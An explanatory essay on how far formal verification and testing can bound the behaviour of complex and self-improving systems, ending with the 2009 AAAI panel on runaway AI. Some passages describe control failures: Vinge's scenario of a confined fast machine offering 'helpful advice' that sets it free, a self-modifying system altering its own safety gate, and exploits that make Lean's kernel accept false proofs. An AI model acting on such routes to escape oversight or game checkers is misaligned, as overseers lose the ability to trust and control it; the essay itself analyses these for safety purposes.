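# How far verification can bound the behaviour of complex and self-improving systems

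## What it means to bound a system's behaviour

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, or exhaustive analysis by computer, to establish what a system can and cannot do. Testing shows what happened in a limited number of runs, whereas verification aims to establish what holds for every run, including those nobody has tried. Interest in applying it to artificial intelligence dates back to at least 2009, when *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported that a panel of leading AI researchers doubted that machine intelligence would run out of control, but wanted more research on verifying "the range of behaviors of complex computational systems".

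How far verification can reach depends a good deal on whether the system is a fixed program, a neural network or a machine that rewrites itself. But the same vocabulary applies to all three, and a set of traffic lights is enough to explain most of it.

### A controller and its behaviours

Take a crossing of two roads, one running north–south and the other east–west. Each road has a light that shows red, yellow or green, so there are nine combinations of colours. Write "green/red" when north–south has green and east–west has red. The controller starts at green/red. Once a second a timer ticks, and at each tick the controller either waits or carries out a rule that applies:

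- If north–south is green, turn it yellow.
- If north–south is yellow, turn it red and turn east–west green.
- If east–west is green, turn it yellow.
- If east–west is yellow, turn it red and turn north–south green.

This is a state machine. Leslie Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, describes one as a set of states, a set of correct initial states, a relation that gives the possible next states from each state, and a formula specifying which steps must eventually happen. The crossing has no such formula yet. Each endless sequence of states that the machine can produce is one of its possible behaviours.

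Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a property as a set of sequences too. A system S has the property P when every behaviour of S lies inside P:

Behaviours(S) ⊆ P

Bounding a system's behaviour means establishing an inclusion of this kind. The set of all sequences bounds every system but excludes nothing, so a useful bound must be small enough to exclude the behaviours people fear. Somebody has to choose P by writing a specification, which is a precise statement of which behaviours are acceptable. For the crossing, the obvious choice is "never both green".

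### Checking every case

To check it, start from green/red and collect whatever can follow.

| State (north–south/east–west) | Next state if the controller moves on | Both green? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| green/red | yellow/red | no |
| yellow/red | red/green | no |
| red/green | red/yellow | no |
| red/yellow | green/red | no |

The search finds no new states after the fourth, so it stops. The controller can reach four of the nine combinations, and green/green is not among them. Weissenbacher (2024), in lecture slides for a verification course at TU Wien, uses the same assertion about two lights to introduce the simplest possible model checker, a program that visits every reachable state and tests the assertion there.

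The system has only four states, but it can either wait or move on at every tick, so after 30 ticks there are 2³⁰ possible histories, just over a billion. The check covers all of them, and all longer ones, because every history ends in one of the four states.

Suppose the controller counts how many ticks in a row it has waited, and a coding error turns both lights green when the count reaches 30. If it waits with probability one half at each tick, the fault takes about 68 years to appear, on average. Watching the crossing for a day without seeing a failure shows only that it didn't fail that day. Watching it for 3,000 separate days without a failure supports an estimate, with 95% confidence, that it fails on fewer than about one day in a thousand. (The rule of thumb for this upper limit is 3/n, for n independent runs without a failure.) The estimate holds only while future conditions resemble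 those of the test. If heavy traffic makes the controller wait nine times in ten, the average time to the fault drops to under four minutes. An exhaustive check finds the fault after examining at most 120 combinations of lights and count, regardless of the odds of waiting.

This problem is acute in programs that run several processes at once. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, argued that these programs have too many possible execution sequences to test exhaustively, and that one not proved correct will probably have subtle errors.

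Listing states also fails once there are too many of them, or infinitely many. The alternative is to reason about the rules. Each rule that turns one light green turns the other red in the same step. So if the lights are not both green before a step, they are not both green after it. Since they do not start out both green, they are never both green.

The same reasoning fails for "never both yellow", even though that property also holds for the crossing. Green/yellow satisfies it, but the first rule leads from there to yellow/yellow. Although the controller never reaches green/yellow, the argument doesn't rule that state out. We can instead prove a stronger property, that exactly one light is red. Every rule preserves this property, and it excludes both yellow/yellow and green/green. Lamport calls such a statement an inductive invariant, meaning that it still holds after a step from any state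 that satisfies it, even a state the system can never reach. Finding an inductive invariant is often the hard part of a proof.

### Approximations, soundness and completeness

For large systems, most automatic tools compute an over-approximation instead of the exact set of behaviours. An over-approximation is a set that contains every real behaviour and possibly others, so if it contains no bad behaviour, the system has none.

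For the crossing, one could merge yellow and green into "not red". This leaves two states, one for each road that has the red light, and shows with half the work that both lights can never be green at once. But the merged model also allows a light to go straight from green to red, which the real controller never does. A checker that uses this model therefore cannot confirm that yellow always comes in between, and raises a false alarm.

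A checker is sound if it never approves something that lacks the property, and complete if it never rejects something that has it. The merged-state checker is sound but not complete. A test suite that approves whatever passes is complete if the tests themselves are right, but it is not sound, because it will approve the controller with the 68-year fault. Either property is easy to achieve alone; for example, a checker that rejects everything is sound. For programs in general, no checker can be sound, complete and certain to finish, a limit that goes back to theorems from 1936.

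### What the check misses

If the red lamp on the north–south road burns out, the controller is still in the state red/green and "never both green" is still true, but drivers from the north see a dark signal and some keep going. The check doesn't cover this failure because it was done on a model that doesn't include the lamps.

One can enlarge the model to include faults or drivers' behaviour. *Extending the Real-Time Maude Semantics of Ptolemy to Hierarchical DE Models* (2010) describes a car light and a pedestrian light with an error mode as well as a normal one, and states for the whole system that the two lights are never both green. This covers only the faults someone thought to include. *Model Checking as Program Verification by Abstract Interpretation (Extended Version)* (2025) includes the cars, pairing the colour of the light with whether the car stops or drives, and shows that "red,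 driving" is unreachable. This result applies only to drivers who obey traffic lights, because the model includes no others.

The specification for this crossing is wrong because it requires only that the lights are never both green. The controller turns one road green at the same instant as it turns the other red, so a car that entered late on yellow is still in the middle when the cross traffic gets its green. The proof is correct, but cars can still collide. The engineers wanted both roads to stay red for a few seconds between greens, but they left that out of the specification.

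A proof's trusted base is everything the proof assumes. Here it includes the wiring, the lamps, the timer, the program that ran the search, and the specification. Verification mainly moves trust into this base rather than removing it, but people can then at least list what they are trusting.

### Safety and liveness

If the same four rules start from red/red, no rule applies, so traffic on both roads waits forever and the lights are never both green. Baier and Katoen's *Principles of Model Checking* gives a similar example, in which two lights that coordinate their changes both start at red and each blocks while it waits for the other. Hillel Wayne points out in the newsletter Computer Things that a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property.

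A safety property states that something bad never happens, and a liveness property states that something good eventually happens. Lamport drew this distinction in 1977. If a behaviour violates a safety property, there is a definite point by which it has done so, and no continuation can repair it. Under Alpern and Schneider's definition of liveness, every finite history has some continuation that satisfies the property. They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

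Someone monitoring a running system can detect a safety violation when it happens, but can never detect a liveness violation, because the required event might still occur. Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. For example, "East–west turns green within two minutes" is a safety property, because it has been violated if the light hasn't turned green after two minutes.

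The crossing as described is not live, because the controller may wait at every tick for ever, and then east–west never gets its green. Proving liveness requires the fourth part of Lamport's state machine, which here is an assumption that the controller does not wait for ever. The proof then counts the moves left until the next green. From yellow/red, north–south is three moves away, and each move lowers the count, which cannot fall for ever, so the green eventually comes. But the proof now relies on the timer, whose reliability becomes part of the trusted base.

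### Proof assistants and their kernels

Software such as a compression program has too many possible inputs to list, so a bound on its behaviour has to come from a general proof. Such proofs are long and easy to get wrong. People, and lately AI systems, can write them in a formal language using a proof assistant, a program that checks every step. Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are well-known examples.

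All of them need just a small part to be correct. Lean's reference manual describes a minimal kernel that only checks finished proofs. A large body of automation around it searches for proofs, and if a bug there produces nonsense, the kernel rejects it. So it matters little who or what wrote the proof, which is much of the appeal when the writer is an AI system that nobody fully trusts. But Lean's guide to validating proofs explains that the software can establish only that someone has proved a statement, not that it is the statement they intended.

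The kernel is itself a program, and it has bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers, produced with AI help. The proof was invalid because it exploited a kernel bug, according to the account that skybrian quoted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. According to the release notes for Lean 4.32.2 (2026), the bug let a malicious program get any theorem accepted, and the release fixes it. In September, Lean 4.34.0 (2026) removed three more ways to prove a contradiction, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found with the company's internal models. Each needs an input built for the purpose, so an honest mathematician is unlikely to trigger one by accident. However, Lean's guide classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones, and recommends running them through several independently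 written kernels. That helps, though one of the September proofs of a contradiction also got past an independent checker.

Users can also widen the trusted base and barely notice. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a nonsense proof that Lean accepted even though its kernel had no fault. The proof used an option that makes Lean accept the results of compiled code without checking them. For one text-slicing function, the compiled code and the logical definition gave different answers, and anything can be proved from that contradiction. Lean's command for listing a theorem's assumptions does show the extra assumption that this option adds.

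AI agents wrote the compression library lean-zip and proved it correct in Lean. Its main theorem is that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte gives back the original. That theorem alone would also hold for two functions that leave the data untouched. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a Claude agent ran over 105 million automated tests against the library and found no memory errors in the verified application code. The proof held, but the agent found two bugs outside it: a crash in the part that reads archive headers, which had no proofs, and a memory error in Lean's own runtime, which every compiled Lean program relies on.

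### When the system can change itself

In all of these examples, the program stays the same while people reason about it. Under self-modification this is no longer true, because the system changes its own code, parameters or tools. Suppose the traffic controller is allowed to rewrite its rules to shorten queues. Once it does, the proof about the original four rules is still correct, but those rules no longer control the crossing.

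One could treat the rules as part of the state and check every rulebook the controller might adopt. Even for this simple crossing, there are 9⁹ (about 387 million) rulebooks that assign one successor to each of the nine colour combinations. If the controller can write arbitrary programs, there is no finite list to check.

The other approach is to leave the new rules open but require every change to pass a fixed gate. If the first version is safe, and the gate lets through only safe versions, then every version is safe. This is the invariant argument applied to versions instead of states. But a new rulebook may be safe from its usual starting state and unsafe from whatever state the lights are in when it takes effect. The argument also requires that the system cannot alter the gate.

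The stakes are highest when each change makes a system better at making the next one. An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems improving their successors. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, and writers on the subject disagree about its speed and shape.

Replacing the gate itself can work, at least in a controlled setting. The 2009 thesis *A self-verifying theorem prover* starts from a proof checker simple enough for people to inspect and builds up to a much more capable one at Level 11. Each level checks a proof that the next accepts only statements the simplest checker could, in principle, also prove. But a person designed all eleven levels beforehand, and the standard they must meet never changes.

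## What proof and testing can establish, 1936 to 1993

No checker can be sound, complete and certain to finish for every program. This follows from a theorem that Alan Turing proved before electronic computers existed.

### The halting problem

Turing's *On Computable Numbers* (1936) showed that no mechanical procedure can decide which statements of formal logic are provable, answering a question posed by David Hilbert. As a step in the proof, Turing showed that no machine can tell, for every machine, whether it will go on printing digits for ever, a property he called "circle-free". Textbooks now usually present the related problem of whether a program halts, or eventually finishes, on a given input.

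Suppose somebody writes a program H that takes any program p and any input x, always finishes, and correctly answers whether p halts on x. A program is a piece of text, so it can also serve as input. We can then use H to write a program D, which takes a program p and does this:

- Ask H whether p halts when its input is its own text.
- If H answers yes, loop for ever.
- If H answers no, stop.

When D runs on its own text, it stops if H's answer is no and loops for ever if H's answer is yes. H is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

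Anyone can confirm that a program p halts on input x by running it until it stops, but if p never stops, this procedure never produces a result. The University of Scranton's *Notes on Webber's Chapter 18* call this kind of procedure a "recognition method" and reserve "decision method" for one that always halts.

### Rice's theorem

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that the limit on deciding whether a program halts applies to every nontrivial property of a program's behaviour. A property is behavioural if it depends only on what the program outputs for each input (including whether it outputs anything), and nontrivial if some programs have it and others don't. Having fewer than 100 lines, for example, is not a behavioural property and is easy to check.

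The proof turns any checker for such a property into a solution of the halting problem. Suppose a program that loops for ever on every input lacks the property. (If it has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property, and deciding one decides the other.) Let G be a program that has the property. For any program p and input x, let Q be a program that, on input y, runs p on x, ignores the result, and then runs G on y. If p halts on x, Q behaves exactly like G and has the property. If p doesn't halt on x, Q loops for ever on every input and lacks the property. Checking Q for the property would therefore decide whether p halts on x.

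The same argument applies to the traffic lights. A controller could run the crossing normally, execute a little more of p at every tick, and turn both lights green if p ever halts. This controller satisfies "never both green" exactly when p never halts.

### What the theorems leave open

These theorems rule out a single procedure that always halts and decides a nontrivial behavioural property for every program. It is still possible to prove things about a particular program, as the four-state check of the crossing did.

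There is also a limit on what can be proved about particular programs. For every sound system of axioms whose proofs we can list, some program runs forever without the system being able to prove it. Suppose instead that a system could prove "p never halts" for every program p that never halts. We could then run any program p while listing the system's proofs, and eventually either p would halt or a proof that it never halts would appear. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Adding axioms can make the missing proof possible for a given program, but the same argument then applies to the larger system.

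Another way around the theorems is to restrict the programming language. The questions are decidable for programs with finitely many states. A column in Communications of the ACM recounts how Clarke and Emerson, and independently Queille and Sifakis, turned this into model checking in the early 1980s. Every real computer has finitely many states, but one kilobyte of memory alone has 2⁸¹⁹², a number with 2,467 digits. Milder restrictions leave some questions undecidable. If every loop must fix its number of repetitions before it starts, every program halts, but no procedure can decide whether such a program outputs zero for some input. This is because the program can take a number n as input, simulate another program for n steps, and output zero if that program has stopped by then.

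Most practical tools leave the programming language unrestricted and sometimes return "unknown". They are sound and always finish, but they reject some correct programs, which programmers must then rewrite or prove correct by hand. A system that checks its own successors could likewise adopt only those it can prove safe.

### Proving a loop correct

Turing was also early with proofs about programs. In June 1949 he gave a talk in Cambridge, "Checking a Large Routine", that Bowen describes as arguably the first paper on formal methods. Turing proposed that a programmer attach assertions to points in the program, so that someone else could check each one separately and conclude that the whole was right. Robert Floyd developed this idea for flowcharts in 1967. In 1969 Tony Hoare turned it into a logic for program text, whose basic statement is

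{P} S {Q}

This means that if P holds before the program S runs, and S finishes, then Q holds afterwards. Hoare's rule for loops uses an inductive invariant. When the loop ends, the invariant still holds and the loop's condition no longer does.

Here is a program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n, where n is zero or more:

```
i := 0
s := 0
while i < n:
    i := i + 1
    s := s + i
```

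We want to show that it ends with s = n(n+1)/2. Take as the invariant that s = i(i+1)/2 and i ≤ n.

1. At the start both i and s are 0, so the invariant holds.
2. Suppose it holds and i < n. The loop raises i by one, so i is still at most n. It then adds the new i to s, giving i(i+1)/2 + (i+1) in terms of the old i. That equals (i+1)(i+2)/2, which is what the invariant requires for the new i.
3. When the loop ends, i is no longer less than n. Since i ≤ n, it follows that i = n, and so s = n(n+1)/2.

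None of this shows that the loop ends. To prove that, we need a quantity that keeps falling towards zero, just as we do to prove that the light at the crossing will turn green again. Here we can use n − i.

Often this quantity is harder to find. In letters printed as Communications of the ACM's *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979), one writer described a colleague who was stumped by a short program that sorts 100 numbers. The program compares neighbours, swaps them if they are out of order, and steps back after a swap, so its position I wanders up and down. The writer was a mile down the interstate when the answer came, and drove back to deliver it. If U counts all pairs that are out of order, whether neighbours or not, then 2U − I + 99 falls on every pass. A step forward without a swap lowers it by 1. A swap removes one such pair, which lowers it by 2, and the step back raises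 it by 1. (At the first position the program can't step back after a swap, so it steps forward and the quantity falls by 3.)

### Whether anyone would believe the proofs

That story was a retort to De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), who had claimed in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that nobody would ever run into a friend's office with a program verification, and that program verification was therefore doomed.

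De Millo and colleagues began with how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. A mathematician explains a proof to colleagues, referees read it, and other people restate, generalise and use it. This process exposes errors, though sometimes slowly. Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw. De Millo and colleagues argued that a program verification gets no such scrutiny because it is long, shallow and dull. They imagined a programmer who feeds a 300-line program to an automatic verifier, gets back 20,000 lines of proof with the message "VERIFIED", and can only believe the result blindly or not at all.

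They also objected that people's wishes for a program are informal, so no proof can cover the step from those wishes to a formal specification. They added that real specifications are long and peculiar; the payroll of the French national railway needed more than 3,000 pay rates. Finally, they pointed out that changing one line can wreck a program, and saw no reason why a verification of one version should carry over to the next.

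The letters that followed were divided, and several readers were delighted. Richard Hill, who worked on statistical software, could not recall a case where a proof of correctness would have been useful, because the expensive mistakes were in the specifications. Lamport replied that a program with no demonstration of why it is correct is only a conjecture. He compared programmers who rely on test cases to geometers before Euclid, who could only test a theorem on some diagrams.

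The longest reply came from the man with the sorting program, whom *Social processes, program verification and all that* (Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan, 2009) identifies as Maurer. He conceded that one can prove that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification is what the users wanted, so a verified program might still send out a check for $0.00 because its specification didn't rule that out. He did not concede the point about changes. If a programmer alters one subroutine, he argued, the proofs of all the others still stand, so the proof should change only somewhat more than the program does. To the objection that nobody would read the proofs, he replied that nobody reads the machine code a compiler produces either. People trust the compiler, and he hoped they would come to trust verifiers.

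In 1979 this was mostly hope, and De Millo and colleagues could still write that nobody had verified a working system. Machine-checked proof later supplied what the compiler analogy needed. Paulson's *Computational Logic* (2017) traces one line of this work to Robin Milner's "LCF approach", in which, as with Lean's kernel, users' own proof-searching code can't compromise correctness. A reader who trusts the kernel only has to read the statement, not the 20,000 lines that prove it. Another letter in 1979 had raised the question of who would verify the verifier. A kernel leaves much less to verify, but the bugs found in Lean's kernel in 2026 show that the question remains.

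The length of formal proofs mattered less than De Millo and colleagues expected. They cited an estimate that a formal proof of one of Ramanujan's conjectures, starting from set theory and elementary analysis, would take 2,000 pages. But a formal proof can cite lemmas that the machine has already checked, just as an ordinary proof cites earlier lemmas. By 2009, Asperti and colleagues report, people had machine-checked the four-colour theorem and other large results in developments of 30,000 to 75,000 lines.

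The social process failed with Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres. The proof used a great deal of computer calculation. After three years, the referees believed the proof was correct but could not check all of it. Hales then began a project to have a proof assistant check it.

De Millo and colleagues were wrong that nobody can have good reason to believe a proof that nobody reads, but they were right about specifications. A machine can check that a payroll program follows 3,000 rules, but someone who understands what the program is for still has to read the rules. Machine checking also didn't settle whether proofs were worth the effort. In 1995, Hoare partly retracted his 1969 vision, writing that the world did not suffer much from the problems his research was meant to solve.

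### Whether a proof can cover a physical machine

The sum program has a bug that the proof doesn't exclude. The proof is about whole numbers of any size, but many computers store a whole number in 32 bits, and the largest that fits is 2,147,483,647. For n = 65,535 the sum is 2,147,450,880, which just fits, but for n = 65,536 the sum is too large, and on a typical machine the program returns a negative number.

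The philosopher James Fetzer (1988) argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* that program verification was impossible in principle because it rested on a category mistake. Paulson (2025) summarises the argument in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*. On this account, a program sits in the memory of a physical computer, so logic can establish properties of the program in the abstract but cannot guarantee that they hold when a real machine runs it.

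Paulson replies that physicists also prove theorems about models, and use them to land people on the moon. The argument he is answering works only against someone who claims that verification makes testing unnecessary. In *Fetzer*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, Ladkin holds that the argument fails because it leaves out specifications. A proof relates a program text to a specification, and since both are abstract, nothing about hardware can make the proof wrong. On the other side, the blogger egdaylight complains that computer scientists often say "program" when they mean a mathematical model of one.

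Fetzer's premise seems right, but his conclusion seems much too strong. Every verification has the form "if the machine behaves like the model, then the program meets its specification", and engineers can often weaken the assumption about the machine. Maurer had already said in 1979 that a proof which ignores word size is incomplete and needs a further proof about the machine code. For the sum program, adding 32-bit arithmetic to the model exposes the bug at once, and the program can be proved correct again if we require n ≤ 65,535. No theorem can rule out the chip overheating, so somebody has to test for that. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a full proof, told Paulson that they still test the code that the proof assumes is correct, the timing, and whether the kernel's interface is what they intended.

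But testing has its own weakness, because a program that works on some inputs may fail on others. An experienced motorist can guess after a short drive how a car will handle a steep hill. Paulson compares a computer to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blow underneath it. Similarly, the sum program passes for every n up to 65,535 and fails at 65,536.

### How long failure-free testing takes

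One can still ask how rare a failure a given amount of testing can exclude. Suppose a system fails with probability p in each hour of use, independently of what happened before. Its chance of getting through t hours without failing is

(1 − p)ᵗ ≈ e⁻ᵖᵗ

where the approximation is very good for small p. Say we run the system for t hours and it never fails. To claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below p, we need a test that a system with rate p would have had at most a 5% chance of passing:

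e⁻ᵖᵗ ≤ 0.05, so t ≥ ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p

The 3/n rule for the traffic lights follows from this. For one failure per billion hours, p is 10⁻⁹, so the test takes 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. If the system fails once during the test, the required time rises to about 4.7/p hours.

The figure of one in a billion comes from civil aviation. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) quote a requirement of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour for passenger aircraft, and one of 10⁻¹² for a processor on urban trains. Even at the aviation rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft operating for 30 years has about a one in ten chance that a given critical system will fail catastrophically at least once.

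In principle, 340,000 copies running in parallel could finish the test in a year if each received its own independent stream of realistic inputs. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing in a ten-hour mission. The expected wait for the first failure is over 1.1 million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000. They noted that budgets for such expensive systems rarely allow more than ten copies.

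A Bayesian calculation does not remove the difficulty. Littlewood and Strigini showed that someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and sees a system run for t hours without failure, should give even odds that it will survive another t hours. This observer would have to see a billion hours without failure before giving even odds of another billion. Anyone who gives those odds after a thousand hours must have more or less believed them beforehand.

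### Attempts to shorten the wait

Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the improvement that comes as engineers fix the bugs they find. They used data on six programs and assumed that each fix would keep lowering the failure rate by the same factor. Even then, finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Progress slows because frequent faults show up early and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, in which case the earlier failure-free hours are poor evidence about the new version.

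Redundancy is another approach, in which three teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority output. How much this helps depends on whether the versions fail independently. If they do, and each fails once in a million runs, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of one program written, ran them on a million inputs, and found far more coincident failures than independence predicts. One explanation is that some inputs are hard for everybody. Butler and Finelli added that testing can't establish independence at the level required. If versions fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing probably won't reveal it.

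### When the test differs from use

All of these calculations, like the estimate for the traffic lights, assume that the test inputs are statistically representative of the inputs the system will meet in use. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from its reliability in another. People who estimate how often a language model produces some rare and dangerous output face the same difficulty.

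Faster computers have since made longer tests possible. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observed that engineers can now simulate very long periods of operation, but must then establish whether the simulation is realistic and whether the software that judges the answers is right. They also denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what can be shown, which depends on the system and the evidence. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that quantifying software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case.

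Proof covers rare inputs as well as common ones, so it doesn't require 340,000 years of testing, but it doesn't produce a failure rate. If engineers are 99.9% sure that a proof and all its assumptions are right, and know nothing about how the system behaves if any of them is wrong, the cautious course is to allow for a one-in-a-thousand chance that the system fails. Lowering that to one in a billion would take extraordinary confidence in the assumptions. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

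Regulators still had to decide whether to approve safety-critical software. The British Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320, which depends on flight-critical software, although *Design for Validation* reports that its head of avionics admitted the Authority could not fully verify that software. The British nuclear industry was more cautious. Its guidelines in the early 1990s told engineers never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and to rely on separate safety mechanisms for any further reliability they needed. At that rate, 3/p is 30,000 failure-free demands, which is feasible to test. The safety of the whole plant then depends on the software and the other mechanisms not failing together.

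## The AAAI panel of 2008 and 2009 on runaway machine intelligence

Regulators who approve an aircraft's software can at least assume that it won't design its own replacement. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good considered a machine that would design its own replacement. When the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, set up its panel on the long-term future of AI in 2008, it cited Good and a later version of his argument by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge.

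### Good's intelligence explosion

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued roughly as follows:

1. People will one day build an "ultraintelligent machine", which far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So this machine can design better machines than people can. Since people designed it, that includes machines better than itself.
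4. Its successors can do the same, so there is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, and Good declined to guess what principles they would use. This is a problem for verification, which needs a model of the system.

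Steps 3 and 4 are weaker than they look. Being better than people at designing machines might only mean arriving at the same designs sooner. And a series of ever better machines need not lead to an intelligence explosion. Suppose the first machine has ability 1, the second has 1.5, and each later improvement is half as large as the one before. The machines keep improving but never reach 2. Suppose instead that each machine is twice as able as the last and takes half as long to design, starting with one year. Then the endless series would fit into two years, unless some physical limit stopped it. Good's premises allow either outcome. Which one occurs depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find, and the argument doesn't cover that.

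A reader commenting on *The Singularity* (2009), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, noted that an increasing series can have a limit, and added an objection from computability. If machine A can build machine B, then A can also simulate B, so B can do nothing that A could not do in principle. The same reader answered that speed matters, since a person who does one operation a second needs more than 31 years to count to a billion.

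### Vinge and Kurzweil

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) gave the event its popular name, the singularity. Vinge told a NASA symposium that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come through AI, computer networks, closer links between people and computers, or biology. He expected progress to then run away "beyond any hope of control".

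The forecast rested mostly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. At a 1992 workshop that Vinge described, most participants thought computers were ten to forty years from matching the raw power of the brain. Vinge also wrote that if single neurons compute far more than most people believed, the hardware of the day might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Hardware performance would then level off in the early 2000s, and no runaway would follow.

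Vinge doubted that people could keep such a machine under control. Confinement would fail because a machine that thinks a million times faster than its keepers gets a year of thinking every 32 seconds, and could work out "helpful advice" that would incidentally set it free. Built-in rules would fail because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable, and competition would favour people who built the more dangerous kind. Verification involves a similar trade-off, because a sound checker that always finishes must reject some safe systems.

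The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the singularity a hopeful idea. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he predicted that it would come in 2045 and that people would merge with their machines and escape ageing and most disease. Vinge had been less sure that such a future would be good. He argued that a mind that lived for thousands of years without growing would come to resemble a repeating tape loop, and that one that kept growing might have little in common with the person it had been.

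### The panel

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, then AAAI's president, convened the panel and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The other 23 members included the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, the machine-learning researchers Tom Mitchell and Andrew Ng, and Sebastian Thrun, who had led the team behind the self-driving car Stanley. Neither Vinge nor Kurzweil was a member.

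The panel's members worked in three groups. David McAllester chaired the group on pace, concerns and control, and David Waltz chaired the group on ethical and legal questions. Milind Tambe's group was titled "Potentially Disruptive Advances: Nature and Timing" on AAAI's website, but the written report described it as a group on shorter-term challenges, and the group's findings included no dates.

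After several months of email and phone calls, 19 of the 25 members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA, then a new technique for modifying genes. Horvitz and Selman liked the symbolism but warned against taking it too far. The biologists had paused their own experiments and urgently needed to decide what to do, whereas AI was making "relatively graceful" progress. IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) records that panel members presented their deliberations at a conference in Pasadena on 15 July. The two chairs published an interim report in August.

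### What the panel concluded

McAllester's group reviewed the writing on intelligence explosions, and also the attempts to turn Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics into formal controls on behaviour. It noted that the public, novelists and futurists focused on radical outcomes and overlooked more ordinary opportunities and problems. Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems.

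Horvitz and Selman then reported a shared sense that more research would be valuable on "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors of complex computational systems", with the aim of minimising unexpected outcomes. They did not name a verification method or a class of systems to start with.

Some members also wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and distinguish different kinds. They expected this to show how likely each kind was and what risks it carried. The group suggested telling people outside the field that radical outcomes were unlikely, explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and turning attention to shorter-term problems that people could act on.

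These last two suggestions are in tension, because it is hard to know that an intelligence explosion is unlikely while the term still needs a definition. The halving and doubling series above both fit Good's description, but someone could reasonably think the first probable and the second nearly impossible.

The other two groups dealt with nearer-term problems. Tambe's group called for AI systems that explain their reasoning and hand control back to people smoothly. It also warned that criminals or hostile governments might build malware that learns and reasons about its victims, though the chairs knew of no such case yet. Waltz's group discussed who is liable when an autonomous system causes unforeseen harm, and what happens when machines display emotions they don't have.

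### What was missing

The interim report gives no probability for an intelligence explosion. It calls the likelihood low, but does not state a period over which the "low likelihood" is supposed to hold or give a technical argument for it. Horvitz and Selman recommended sharing the reasons for scientists' comfort, but did not give those reasons. When the book *Singularity Hypotheses* reprinted the interim report in 2012, their abstract still described the final report as not yet issued.

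Even a rough probability would have been useful, because readers could have seen how much later events should change it. According to a book extract in Gizmodo, the Bayesian statistician I. J. Good gave the existence of God a small positive probability so that new evidence could change his estimate. The missing time horizon matters more, because "unlikely in the next ten years" and "unlikely ever" are different claims that need different evidence.

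### Reception

The press covered the panel before its written report came out. In late July *The New York Times* ran a front-page article headlined "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", which Fortnow thought read a bit like bad science fiction. *New Scientist* followed with "Smart machines: What's the worst that could happen?", one of two articles listed in AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*. Anyone who read only the headlines would have thought the researchers were alarmed, but most of the researchers were trying to reassure people.

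McAllester, however, did expect something like an explosion. *The Singularity* recounts a conversation in which McAllester said that computers would definitely outthink humans eventually, and could do so within a couple of decades. The first milestone would be computers that people could converse with easily. The second would be an "AI chain reaction", in which a computer improves itself and the improved version does the same. McAllester placed this earlier than Good had. In Good's argument, the machine starts designing its successors after it surpasses people, but McAllester thought computers would need the chain reaction to match everything people can do. Fortnow disagreed and believed that people are more than Turing machines, but gave no argument for this, and several readers asked for one.

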